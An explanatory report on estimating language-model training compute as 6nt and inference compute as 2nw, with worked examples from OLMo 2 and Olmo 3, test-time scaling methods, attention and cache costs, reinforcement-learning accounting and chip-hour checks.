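# Trading training compute for test-time compute: counting FLOPs with 6nt and 2nw, and when generated tokens can replace pretraining

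## What training compute and test-time compute are

A language model is a program that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It can write an answer of any length by repeatedly picking a piece, adding it to the passage and predicting again. Training compute is the computation used to train the model, and test-time compute is the further computation it uses to answer each question. Each can partly substitute for the other. A model with less training can sometimes match the accuracy of a better-trained one by generating more text before its final answer.

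The pieces of text are called tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside the model that determine its predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred independent experts, describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes in a network. A small model today has a few billion parameters.

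A forward pass runs a token through the whole network to predict the next one. Training compares that prediction with the actual next token. A backward pass then runs through the network in the opposite direction to compute how each parameter should change to reduce the error. Answering a question requires only forward passes.

Training starts with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous text collection, often trillions of tokens long. Post-training is any training after that, such as teaching the model to follow instructions or rewarding it for correct solutions. Developers also save copies of the model partway through training, called checkpoints, which researchers can use to study one model at many levels of training. Inference is the use of a trained model, and test-time compute is the computation used for inference on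 a single task.

Training compute and test-time compute are both measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Chip makers use a similar abbreviation, FLOPS, for speed in operations per second, and the two are easy to mix up. Multiplying a chip's speed by the number of seconds it runs gives the number of FLOPs.

Two formulas estimate FLOPs from a model's size and token counts. Training takes about 6nt FLOPs, where n is the number of parameters and t is the number of training tokens. Generating text takes about 2nw FLOPs, where w is the number of words the model writes. The letters follow *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), a paper by Essential AI. Most other papers write N and D for n and t. Strictly, w should count tokens, since the model runs a forward pass for each token.

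Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOPs, and generating a 1,000-token answer with it takes 1.4 × 10¹³. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math 101* (2023) gives roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second as the speed a developer should expect from one A100, a widely used AI chip of that period. At that rate, a thousand A100s would need about 16 days for the training run.

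### Three ways to spend more on an answer

Suppose someone asks a model how many pencils a shop has left if it starts with 17 boxes of 24 and sells 39. The answer is 369. A model that replies with only the number has to do the multiplication and the subtraction in one or two forward passes, because it runs only one forward pass per new token.

A longer chain of thought lets the model work in steps. The model writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, that the sum is 408, and that 408 minus 39 is 369. It can use each written result in later passes. If the working takes 40 tokens and the answer alone takes two, the model uses twenty times as much compute by writing out the working. The chain can also get longer when the model checks its steps and corrects mistakes. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of this kind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*,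 capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pretraining.

Repeated sampling relies on generation being partly random. Ten runs on the pencil question give ten different workings. Perhaps six end in 369, three in 447 (the model added 39 instead of subtracting it) and one in 389. The simplest way to choose an answer is a majority vote, which gives 369. The ten runs use ten times the compute of a single run, since w includes the tokens in all ten workings.

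The method of choosing among sampled answers matters because a model can generate the right answer without it being the one chosen. If a single run is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent runs is right is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.3 and ten runs, that is 97%. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, average this probability over all the questions in a test and call the result by its usual name, pass@k. This measure counts a question as solved if any of the k answers is right, even if there is no way to tell which one. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, therefore separate this coverage from the accuracy of the answer the user finally gets, and they point out that extra wrong candidates can even displace a right one. For example, if a model gives the right answer, 369, in 30% of runs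 and 447 in 40%, drawing more samples makes a majority vote more likely to choose 447.

A verifier-guided search checks the working before it is complete. A verifier is anything that judges whether an answer or a step is right, such as a test for a computer program, a proof checker, or a second model trained for the job. On the pencil question, the model might propose three first steps. The verifier scores "17 × 20 = 340" highly and "17 × 24 = 428" poorly, and the search continues only from the better ones. Many systems use a process reward model for this, which *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes as a verifier that rewards the correctness of each step. Search wastes fewer tokens on unpromising workings, but the verifier also needs compute. Zhao and Ren therefore count both generation and verification for each candidate, and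 add a term for coordinating the whole process. A 2nw count that covers only the model's own tokens understates the compute that search uses.

None of the three is best in every case. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) compared well-known strategies on eight open models and four reasoning datasets, generating more than thirty billion tokens, and found that the best choice varied with the type of model, the difficulty of the problem and the compute budget. So a statement such as "ten times the inference compute" is incomplete without a description of how the model used that compute.

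### One training bill, many inference bills

Whichever method a system uses, generating extra tokens typically doesn't change the model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes test-time scaling from learning on the grounds that test-time scaling leaves no lasting change once inference ends. The model has to generate the working again when the next person asks about pencils, whereas the developer does the training once and every later user benefits.

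Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, call this the "train-once-deploy-many" property. They note that a company can justify spending more on training a frontier model than anyone could on one person's education, because it can run as many copies of the model as it has chips for. Training such a model commonly takes tens of thousands of chips, while running a copy takes a few dozen.

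Dividing 6nt by 2nw gives 3t/w, so the ratio of training compute to the compute for one answer doesn't depend on the number of parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter model above, training takes as much compute as generating 12 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. If long reasoning increases the answers to 100,000 tokens, the figure falls to 120 million. A researcher who runs a model on a few thousand test questions will never get near either number, but a company with a popular chat service may pass 120 million quickly.

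### Curves of equal accuracy

Different combinations of training and inference can reach the same accuracy, say 80% on some test. The table lists such combinations for checkpoints of one 7-billion-parameter model, with invented token counts.

| Training tokens | Training FLOPs | Tokens per answer needed for 80% | Inference FLOPs per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²² | never reaches 80% | – |
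| 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10²² | 20,000 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 3,000 | 4.2 × 10¹³ |
| 4 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ | 1,000 | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| 8 trillion | 3.4 × 10²³ | 800 | 1.1 × 10¹³ |

An iso-accuracy curve shows all the pairs of training compute and inference compute per answer that give the same accuracy. With training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis, the curve drops steeply at the left, bends, and runs almost flat to the right, roughly like a capital L.

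The left arm of the curve is steep because extra tokens don't help a model that lacks what a question requires. Zhao and Ren give an extreme case in which a model always solves half the questions and never solves the other half, so its pass@k is 50% however many samples it draws. Real models don't divide questions so cleanly, but as training compute falls, there are more questions they can't solve with any number of samples, until no amount of test-time compute reaches the target. If the method for choosing among the samples is imperfect, that limit is reached at a higher level of training compute.

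At the other end, the curve flattens because even a very well-trained model has to generate some minimum number of tokens to write the answer and, on hard problems, probably some working too. Further training can't reduce the token count below that minimum. The flattening also depends on n staying fixed, as it does for checkpoints of one model. If the extra training compute goes into a larger model, each token takes more compute, and the curve can turn upward again even while the number of tokens falls.

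The trade works between the arms, over a range that Epoch AI says usually spans a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Essential AI plotted such curves for checkpoints of an open model, and they slope downward as expected. The most recent evidence for the full L comes from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, in which Ruiloba Portilla (2026) sorted published benchmark results by training compute and by tokens used, averaged the five best scores in each group, and found rough L-shapes. In every release period he looked at, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens.

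That is better evidence for the general picture than for any exact curve. His vertical axis shows tokens instead of FLOPs, so a token from a huge model counts the same as one from a tiny model. His groups also mix models from different developers and dates, which differ in much besides training compute.

### Matching accuracy and saving compute

All points on an iso-accuracy curve have the same accuracy, but they require different amounts of total compute. People who discuss the trade often confuse matching accuracy with saving compute. An experiment with a few thousand test questions can measure how many extra tokens a less-trained model needs to match a better-trained one. Whether the swap saves compute in total also depends on how many questions the model will answer over its lifetime, which a benchmark can't measure.

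In the invented table, the 2-trillion-token checkpoint matches the 4-trillion-token one by generating three times as many tokens per answer. Stopping early saves 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs of training and adds 2.8 × 10¹³ FLOPs to each answer, so the shorter training run uses less total compute until the model has given 3 billion answers, after which the longer run uses less. Zhao and Ren derive the same kind of break-even point for a small model with long training and a large model with less. They divide the extra training compute by the compute saved on each token served. They apply this only to models of matched quality, since otherwise the option that uses less compute may be the worse one.

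Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives an example using lifetime totals in zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOPs). A laboratory uses 1 for training and 100 for inference. If ten times the training compute would let it cut inference compute tenfold with no change in performance, it could use 10 for each, reducing the total from 101 to 20. A laboratory that starts with 100 for training and 1 for inference could get the same reduction by training less and generating longer answers.

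## Estimating training compute as 6nt

Training a language model with n parameters on t tokens takes about 6nt FLOPs, or six FLOPs per parameter per token. Two of the six come from the forward pass and four from the backward pass, nearly all of them in matrix multiplication. For an ordinary model with a short context, the estimate is usually accurate to within about 10%. For a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, it can be wrong by a factor of ten or more unless n counts only the parameters used on each token.

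### Where the 6 comes from

Most of a model's parameters sit in weight matrices, which are large grids of numbers. A layer that turns 1,000 input numbers into 1,000 output numbers has a matrix of a million weights, one for each pair of an input and an output. To compute each output, the layer multiplies every input by the matching weight and adds up the products. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the layer uses two million FLOPs per token.

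The backward pass computes gradients. The gradient of a number is the rate at which the error changes as that number rises. Each layer needs two sets of them:

- **Gradients for the inputs.** These inputs are the outputs of the layer below, which needs their gradients to continue the backward pass. Each input affected 1,000 outputs, so its gradient is a sum of 1,000 products. For 1,000 inputs that makes two million FLOPs.
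- **Gradients for the weights.** The gradient of a weight is its input multiplied by the gradient of its output. Training adds this product to a running total for all the tokens in the batch. A million multiplications and a million additions make another two million FLOPs.

The total is six million FLOPs per token for a million weights. After each batch, training uses the gradients summed over the batch to adjust the weights, which takes a few more operations per weight. But a batch for a large model can hold eight million tokens, so this adds a negligible number of FLOPs per token.

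The formula goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an OpenAI study by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues of how a model's error falls with size, data and compute. They estimated the forward pass at 2n FLOPs per token plus a term for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. The attention term is 2 × layers × context length × width, where width is the number of values that represent a token inside the model. They dropped this term because their models were wide compared with their 1,024-token contexts. They then counted the backward pass as twice the forward pass, for a total of 6n FLOPs per token.

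In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann et al. (2022) counted the operations component by component, including attention, embeddings and the output layer. Their total was 1.03 times 6nt for a model with 73 million parameters, 1.10 times for 305 million and 0.99 times for 6.8 billion. They kept the assumption that the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, so the comparison tests only the forward-pass count.

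Careful counts of a single run can still differ by more than this. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so 6nt gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOPs. The count in the original Gopher paper is 5.76 × 10²³, and Hoffmann and colleagues give 6.3 × 10²³, 25% above the 6nt estimate.

### The training compute of OLMo-2-32B

The Allen Institute for AI released its OLMo 2 models with their data and thousands of checkpoints, so anyone can apply the formula at many stages of training. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* uses eleven pretraining checkpoints of the largest model, OLMo-2-32B. With n = 32 billion, 6nt gives the following estimates of training compute:

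| Training tokens (billions) | 6nt (FLOPs) |
|---|---|
| 546 | 1.05 × 10²³ |
| 604 | 1.16 × 10²³ |
| 1,192 | 2.29 × 10²³ |
| 1,745 | 3.35 × 10²³ |
| 2,517 | 4.83 × 10²³ |
| 3,037 | 5.83 × 10²³ |
| 3,641 | 6.99 × 10²³ |
| 4,237 | 8.14 × 10²³ |
| 4,849 | 9.31 × 10²³ |
| 5,420 | 1.04 × 10²⁴ |
| 6,056 | 1.16 × 10²⁴ |

The last checkpoint has 11 times the training compute of the first. Since n is the same for every checkpoint, a mistake in n or in the constant 6 would change every estimate by the same factor and leave their ratios unchanged. Comparisons between checkpoints of one model are therefore more reliable than comparisons between different models.

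The finished model took more compute than the last row shows. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers continued training from the end of pretraining four separate times on higher-quality data, three times with 100 billion tokens and once with 300 billion, and averaged the four resulting models. All of these tokens count, even though no single run processed them all, because the averaged model depends on every run. The paper gives totals of 6.6 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, which agrees with 6nt.

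### Where the estimate goes wrong

6nt leaves out the arithmetic that attention uses to compare tokens with one another, because that arithmetic involves no parameters. OLMo-2-32B has 64 layers, a width of 5,120 and a training context of 4,096 tokens. For this model, Kaplan and colleagues' attention term adds 2.7 billion FLOPs per token to the forward pass, or 4% of the 64 billion given by 2n. Hoffmann and colleagues' method would add 8%, because it counts every pair of tokens even though a token attends only to those before it.

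The term grows in proportion to the context. At 65,536 tokens, a model of the same shape would need 67% more compute per token than 6n. Developers usually train at such lengths only briefly. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to OLMo 2. Its 32-billion-parameter version was trained on 5.8 trillion tokens, about 100 billion of which were used to extend the context to that length. Even with full attention in every layer, the extension would have raised total training compute by only about 1%. The actual increase was smaller because in three of every four layers each token attends only to a window of 4,096 tokens.

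A longer formula can correct for attention, but it should count the backward pass only once. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) uses a formula whose constants equal six FLOPs per weight, which already covers the backward pass. A standard attention layer of width h has 4h² weights, and the formula gives it 24h² FLOPs before the attention term. The paper then multiplies the result by four to account for the backward pass, which makes 24 FLOPs per weight, so its training totals are about four times what 6nt would give.

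**Embeddings in small models.** A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Looking one up takes almost no arithmetic, but the output layer, which scores every possible next token, has a matrix of the same size and needs the full six FLOPs per weight. Kaplan and colleagues left both matrices out of n. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) lists the resulting errors by model size. In a model with 5.2 million parameters, the output layer holds 4.8 million of them, so omitting it lowers the FLOP count by 93.5%. The error is 34% at 85 million parameters and 8% at 900 million. In OLMo-2-32B, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the output layer makes up less than 2% of the parameters.

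Whether embeddings are counted affected a well-known disagreement about how to scale models. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased model size and data by about 3.2 times each. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan's group left embeddings out of its parameter and compute counts, while Hoffmann's group included them. The choice matters most for models with fewer than 100 million parameters, and many of the models Kaplan's group used were that small.

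For small models, it can be better to measure FLOPs directly than to estimate them with 6nt. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) compared training on ordinary text with training on artificial languages that have tiny vocabularies. A smaller vocabulary means a smaller output layer and fewer FLOPs per token, so comparing runs with equal token counts would have been unfair. They measured the FLOPs of a training step with a counting tool in PyTorch, a common library for neural networks.

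**Mixture-of-experts models.** In a dense model, every token passes through all the weight matrices. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router sends each token through a few of them. For these models, n should be the number of active parameters, which includes the experts that process a given token and the layers that all tokens share. If a model has 100 billion parameters but uses 5 billion per token, putting the total into 6nt overstates its training compute twentyfold. For a large model, this is by far the largest error in this list, and it is easy to make because developers often advertise the total.

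**Repeated data.** The t in 6nt counts every token the model processes, including repeats. In one of Stern and colleagues' experiments, the models had 100 million tokens of ordinary text and a budget of 10¹⁸ FLOPs. A model with 561 million parameters can process roughly 300 million tokens within that budget, so it goes through the text three times. Using the dataset's size as t would therefore give only a third of the actual compute. Repeated tokens can also improve a model less than new ones. Stern and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to four passes were nearly as good as new data, with quickly diminishing gains after that. Two runs with the same 6nt can therefore produce models of different quality.

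### Checking the count against chip-hours

Chips perform more operations than the 6nt estimate, mainly because their memory is limited. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, and storing them all can take more memory than the chips have. Many developers therefore discard some activations and recompute them during the backward pass. EleutherAI estimates that this adds at most one forward pass, which would raise the operations performed from 6nt to 8nt.

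Engineers therefore distinguish hardware FLOPs, which are all the operations the chips carry out, from model FLOPs, which are only those that training mathematically requires. Recomputation adds at most a third to hardware FLOPs and nothing to model FLOPs. Because recomputation doesn't improve the model, model FLOPs are the right quantity for comparing training with test-time compute.

Model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU, is the rate of model FLOPs divided by the chip's advertised peak speed. It gives a second way to estimate training compute:

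training FLOPs ≈ number of chips × seconds × peak speed × MFU

Olmo 3's training speed can be used to check the 6n estimate. Ettinger and colleagues report that each H100, an Nvidia chip, processed 1,960 tokens per second while training the 32-billion-parameter model. Multiplying by 6n gives 3.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, or 38% of the chip's peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴. They report a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of about 41%. The difference comes from attention, which 6n omits and which adds as much as 8% to the FLOPs at their context length of 8,192 tokens.

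An estimate from elapsed time agrees less closely with 6nt. The first 5.5 trillion tokens took 9.5 days on 512 chips and 35 days on 1,024, or about 980,000 chip-hours in all. At an MFU of 41%, that would be 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, but 6nt gives 1.06 × 10²⁴. Most of the gap is time lost to crashes and other interruptions, which the developers include in their day counts. Over the whole period, the chips averaged about 30% of their peak speed.

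MFU also varies widely between projects. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% on H100s, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) quotes 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a measured average of 21% for an Italian model, and well below 10% in post-training. An outsider who assumed 40% when estimating that model's compute from chip-hours would have got almost twice the developers' own figure of 5.7 × 10²² FLOPs. Chip-hours can therefore reveal a tenfold error in a 6nt estimate, such as one caused by using total parameters for a mixture-of-experts model, but they can't settle a 20% disagreement unless the developer also publishes the measured MFU and the downtime.

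The same records show how much compute 6nt leaves out when it is applied only to the final run. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, used about 34,000 chip-hours for the experiments it reports and an estimated 51,000 for the whole project, including preliminary work and failed jobs. That is 50% more, though a research project with thousands of small models may not be typical. Olmo 3's developers ran one post-training stage at four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, to find the best rate. A comparison between training and test-time compute should count only the run that produced the model, because the model's accuracy depends on that run, but an estimate of the developer's total compute should include the other runs too.

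### Counting reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning combines inference and training. The model first generates answers, called rollouts, to a set of problems. A grader scores them, and a training step then makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Generating a rollout uses only forward passes, at about 2n FLOPs per token. Training on it uses a forward and a backward pass, at about 6n FLOPs per token in total. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) therefore counts the compute for each round as 2n × (tokens sampled) + 6n × (tokens trained on).

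If the run trains once on every token that it samples, the sum is 8n per token. Many recipes add further passes. GRPO, a common one, generates a group of answers to each problem and rewards each answer relative to the others in its group. It often includes a reference model, a frozen copy that keeps the trained model from drifting too far. Running the sampled answers through that copy adds 2n, for a total of 10n, the figure in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also gives 10n, or 12n if the system uses a separate pass to recompute how likely each sampled token was. Some methods also use separate models to grade answers or predict rewards. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) lists the compute that each of these models adds, which depends on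 the model's size.

A system can process far more tokens during generation than it trains on. In GRPO, a group whose answers all get the same reward gives the model nothing to learn from, and some systems drop it before the training step. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained an 8.19-billion-parameter agent this way and attributes 89% of the FLOPs to generation and 11% to training. Those shares imply that the system processed about 24 tokens during generation for every token it trained on. Had it trained on all of them, generation would have made up only 25% of the FLOPs. Applying 6n to the rollout tokens would underestimate compute by a quarter if the run trained on all of them, but overestimates it by more than a factor of two here.

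Chip-hours are a poor guide to the FLOPs of this stage, because chips generate text much less efficiently than they train. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that used 16 chips for rollouts and 8 for training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that generation took most of the time and energy in the reinforcement learning for Olmo 3. After the first release, the developers continued that stage for 21 days on 224 chips, or about 113,000 chip-hours, which is 12% of the chip-hours for pretraining. If the chips reached 10% of their peak speed, which is a guess based on the Italian figures, the FLOPs would be about 4% of the pretraining total.

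### When a lab publishes neither n nor t

Many leading developers disclose neither the number of parameters, n, nor the number of training tokens, t. A forecaster could guess both, but if each guess may be off by a factor of two, the product may be off by a factor of four. Rules of thumb don't help much with t. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a training budget, OLMo-2-32B would have been trained on 640 billion tokens, a tenth of the real number.

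Chips and time are usually the better starting point, since large clusters are often reported even when the model's design isn't. Suppose a forecaster knew only that Olmo 3's larger model took about 47 days of pretraining on 1,024 H100s. At peak speed, the chips would have performed 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Assuming an average utilisation of 25–45%, including downtime, gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The published figures, 32 billion parameters and about 5.8 trillion tokens, give 1.1 × 10²⁴, which is within the range. The range's midpoint is about 30% too high, partly because only half of the chips were in use for the first nine and a half days.

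A forecast of this kind should state the type of chip, the number format (peak speeds are higher at lower precision) and the assumed utilisation. It should list reinforcement learning separately, with a lower utilisation, and say whether the total includes failed runs. It should also list synthetic data separately. Generating and filtering post-training data for Olmo 3 took about 4.9 million chip-hours on the Frontier supercomputer, five times the hours used to pretrain the larger model, though on different chips. That work is inference, so 6nt doesn't count it, and laws with compute thresholds have their own rules about whether it counts.

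## Estimating inference compute as 2nw

Generating w tokens with a model of n parameters takes about 2nw FLOPs. The factor of 2 comes from the forward pass, which does one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. The other 4 in the training formula, 6nt, come from the backward pass, which inference doesn't have. The estimate works well for short texts if w includes every token the system processes. It becomes too low as the text grows because it leaves out the arithmetic of attention, and it is a poor guide to time or price at any length.

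### Why the 2 depends on a cache

A model needs only 2n FLOPs per token if it doesn't reprocess earlier tokens. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so the simplest program runs the whole text through the network again at every step. That takes 2n × (1 + 2 + … + w) FLOPs, or about nw². For a 1,000-token answer, this is about 500 times 2nw.

Attention makes the repetition unnecessary. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying the new token's query by an earlier token's key gives a score for how relevant the earlier token is. The layer then adds up the values, weighted by these scores. Since a token attends only to itself and those before it, its key and value stay the same however the text continues. Inference programs therefore store them in a key-value cache. For each new token, the model runs only that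 token through the weight matrices and reads the earlier tokens' keys and values from the cache.

The cache can be large. In each of OLMo-2-32B's 64 layers, Walsh and colleagues divide the width of 5,120 among 40 query heads, which each compute their own attention scores. Each group of five query heads shares one key and one value per token, both 128 numbers long, so a layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token. Across all layers, that makes 131,072 numbers per token, or about 1.1 gigabytes for a 4,096-token text at two bytes per number. Without the sharing, the cache would be five times as large.

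### Tokens and words

Because w counts tokens, a word count must first be converted to tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that 100 tokens make about 75 English words, or about 1.3 tokens per word, and Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the same ratio. If a model with 32 billion parameters writes 1,000 words, then w is about 1,300 and the formula gives 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOPs. Using the word count as w gives 6.4 × 10¹³, which is too low by almost a quarter.

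The number of tokens per word varies with the text and with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues counted 22.9 billion tokens and 16.2 billion words in their training data, or 1.41 tokens per word. Walsh and colleagues' pretraining data has 3.90 trillion tokens and 3.48 trillion words, or 1.12 tokens per word. Part of this difference probably comes from the definition of a word. Kaplan's group used a standard tool that counts the stretches of text between spaces. Walsh's group must have split at least some text more finely, because they list 3.00 million words but 2.74 million tokens for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and splitting only at spaces would not produce more words than tokens.

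Tokenizers also differ between models. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, quotes Anthropic's statement that the same input can produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens with Claude Opus 4.7 as before. For the later Claude Sonnet 5, Willison quotes about 30% more tokens than for Sonnet 4.6. A model that needs 30% more tokens for the same text also needs 30% more forward passes, so anyone comparing two models should count each one's output with its own tokenizer.

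### Tokens that the visible answer leaves out

Before a model writes anything, it has to process the prompt, which takes about 2n FLOPs per prompt token. If the system draws several samples and a verifier chooses among them, every sample counts, as do the verifier's own forward passes. With m prompt tokens, k samples of w tokens each, and a verifier with v parameters, the total is:

inference FLOPs ≈ 2n(m + kw) + 2vk(m + w)

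The first term counts the prompt once, because all the samples can use the same cached keys and values. A system that processes the prompt separately for each sample needs 2nk(m + w) instead. The second term is for a verifier that reads the prompt and one answer at a time and returns a score. If the verifier writes out its reasoning first, those tokens also count.

If the 32-billion-parameter model generates ten samples of 1,300 tokens each from a 500-token prompt, and a 7-billion-parameter verifier checks them, generation takes 8.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs and verification takes 2.5 × 10¹⁴, for a total of 1.1 × 10¹⁵. Applying 2nw only to the one answer the user sees gives 8.3 × 10¹³, which is too low by a factor of 13.

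Commercial services hide some of these tokens. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output although they don't appear in the answer, and an older version of its API can generate several candidate answers without returning them all. The usage record in each response is therefore a better source for w than the length of the returned text.

Agents, which use tools such as web search, can read far more tokens than they write. Anthropic puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a research paper PDF at 125,000. A model that reads such a paper and writes a 1,000-token summary processes 126 times as many tokens as it writes. If the system deletes the cache between steps, the model has to process the paper again at every step.

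### The attention term

The cache saves the model from recomputing keys and values, but each new token's query still has to meet every stored key. For one earlier token in one layer, computing the relevance score takes one multiplication and one addition for each number in the query, or 2 × width FLOPs. Adding the weighted value takes another 2 × width. Over all layers and all earlier tokens, the next token therefore needs

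attention FLOPs ≈ 4 × layers × width × context length

on top of 2n. Width here means the combined width of all the query heads. Sharing keys and values among heads shrinks the cache but doesn't reduce this arithmetic.

Some sources use 2 instead of 4. The difference comes from causal masking, the rule that a token attends only to earlier ones. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, counts every pair of tokens in a text, which gives 4 for the forward pass. With masking, a token has on average only half the text before it, so the average per token is 2 × layers × width × length, which is Kaplan and colleagues' term. During generation, 4 is right for the next token at a given context length, and 2 is right for the average token of an answer that starts from a very short prompt.

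For OLMo-2-32B, the term with the coefficient 4 is 1.31 million FLOPs per token of context. The table compares it with the 64 billion FLOPs given by 2n. The model's training texts were 4,096 tokens long, so the lower rows describe a model of the same shape that can handle longer texts.

| Context length (tokens) | Attention FLOPs for the next token | Relative to 2n | Average over an answer of this length, relative to 2n |
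|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 1.7 × 10⁹ | 3% | 1% |
| 4,096 | 5.4 × 10⁹ | 8% | 4% |
| 16,384 | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | 34% | 17% |
| 49,000 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 100% | 50% |
| 98,000 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 200% | 100% |

Attention takes as much arithmetic as the weights at a context of about 49,000 tokens. An answer has to be about 98,000 tokens long for attention to take half of its total FLOPs. The 1,300-token answer in the earlier example needs only 1% more FLOPs than 2nw.

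A quick rule in *How To Scale Your Model* puts the crossover at eight times the model's width, which would be 41,000 tokens here. The rule assumes that the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token separately, is four times as wide as the rest of the model. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* lists a feed-forward width of 27,648 for OLMo-2-32B, which is 5.4 times the width of the rest of the model. The extra weights raise 2n, so attention compute matches it only at a longer context.

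Developers can also delay the crossover by restricting attention. Ettinger and colleagues give inference costs as one reason for the attention windows in Olmo 3. The same pattern of windows would move the crossover from 49,000 to about 183,000 tokens in a model with OLMo-2-32B's shape.

### Why equal FLOPs take different amounts of time and money

To generate one token, a chip must read every weight from memory, and reading usually takes far longer than the arithmetic. *How fast can an LLM go?*, an engineer's explainer, gives an example with hardware that performs 3.96 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and reads 6.7 × 10¹² bytes per second. On such hardware, with one byte per weight, reading a 32-billion-parameter model takes 4.8 milliseconds, and the 64 billion FLOPs for one token take 0.016 milliseconds. A single user would wait at least 6.2 seconds for a 1,300-token answer, although the arithmetic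 takes only 0.02 seconds.

A service can use the idle time by answering many users at once, since it can read the weights once to generate a token for each of them. In the explainer's example, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights when the hardware processes 295 tokens together. Up to that number, extra users add FLOPs but hardly any time. A long prompt has the same advantage even with one user, because the model can process all its tokens in parallel. Reading a 1,300-token prompt and writing a 1,300-token answer take about the same number of FLOPs, but the answer can take almost 300 times as long.

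How a system uses its test-time compute therefore affects the waiting time. Ten samples of 1,300 tokens each and one chain of 13,000 tokens have the same 2nw. The samples can run in parallel and finish in little more than the time of one, whereas the chain must be generated one token at a time and takes about ten times as long.

Prices reflect some of this. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, although a token of either kind takes about 2n FLOPs. Input read from an existing cache costs $0.20 per million tokens. For another model, Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $20 per million output tokens, $10 if the customer can wait for a batch, and $40 in a faster mode, so the same output can cost four times as much depending on how quickly the customer wants it.

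But prices don't reflect every difference in compute. Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000, even though attention needs far more arithmetic per token in the longer one. Prices also include the company's margin, so dividing a bill by a price per FLOP wouldn't give the number of FLOPs.

### *Kinetics* and the cost of reading the cache

The hardware can read the weights once for many users, but it must read a separate, growing cache for each answer, because each user's text has its own keys and values. It uses each cached number for only a few query heads, five in OLMo-2-32B. How To Scale Your Model concludes that attention during generation is always limited by memory rather than arithmetic.

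Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, asked how this affects the choice between a small model that generates many tokens and a larger one that generates fewer. They measure cost in equivalent FLOPs, which add memory reading to arithmetic. For an answer of w tokens with a negligible prompt, their formula in this report's letters is:

equivalent FLOPs ≈ 2nw + rDw² + IDw²

D is the number of values the cache stores per token, and r is the number of query heads that share each key. The term rDw² is the attention arithmetic summed over the whole answer. The last term converts cache reads into FLOPs using I, the number of operations the hardware could perform in the time it takes to read one byte. The formula leaves out weight reads because it assumes that many users share them.

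With 16-bit numbers, I is about 300 on recent chips. For OLMo-2-32B, r is 5, so reading the cache takes about 60 times as long as the attention arithmetic. The two w² terms together exceed 2nw once the answer is longer than about 1,600 tokens, while the arithmetic term alone exceeds it only after 98,000 tokens.

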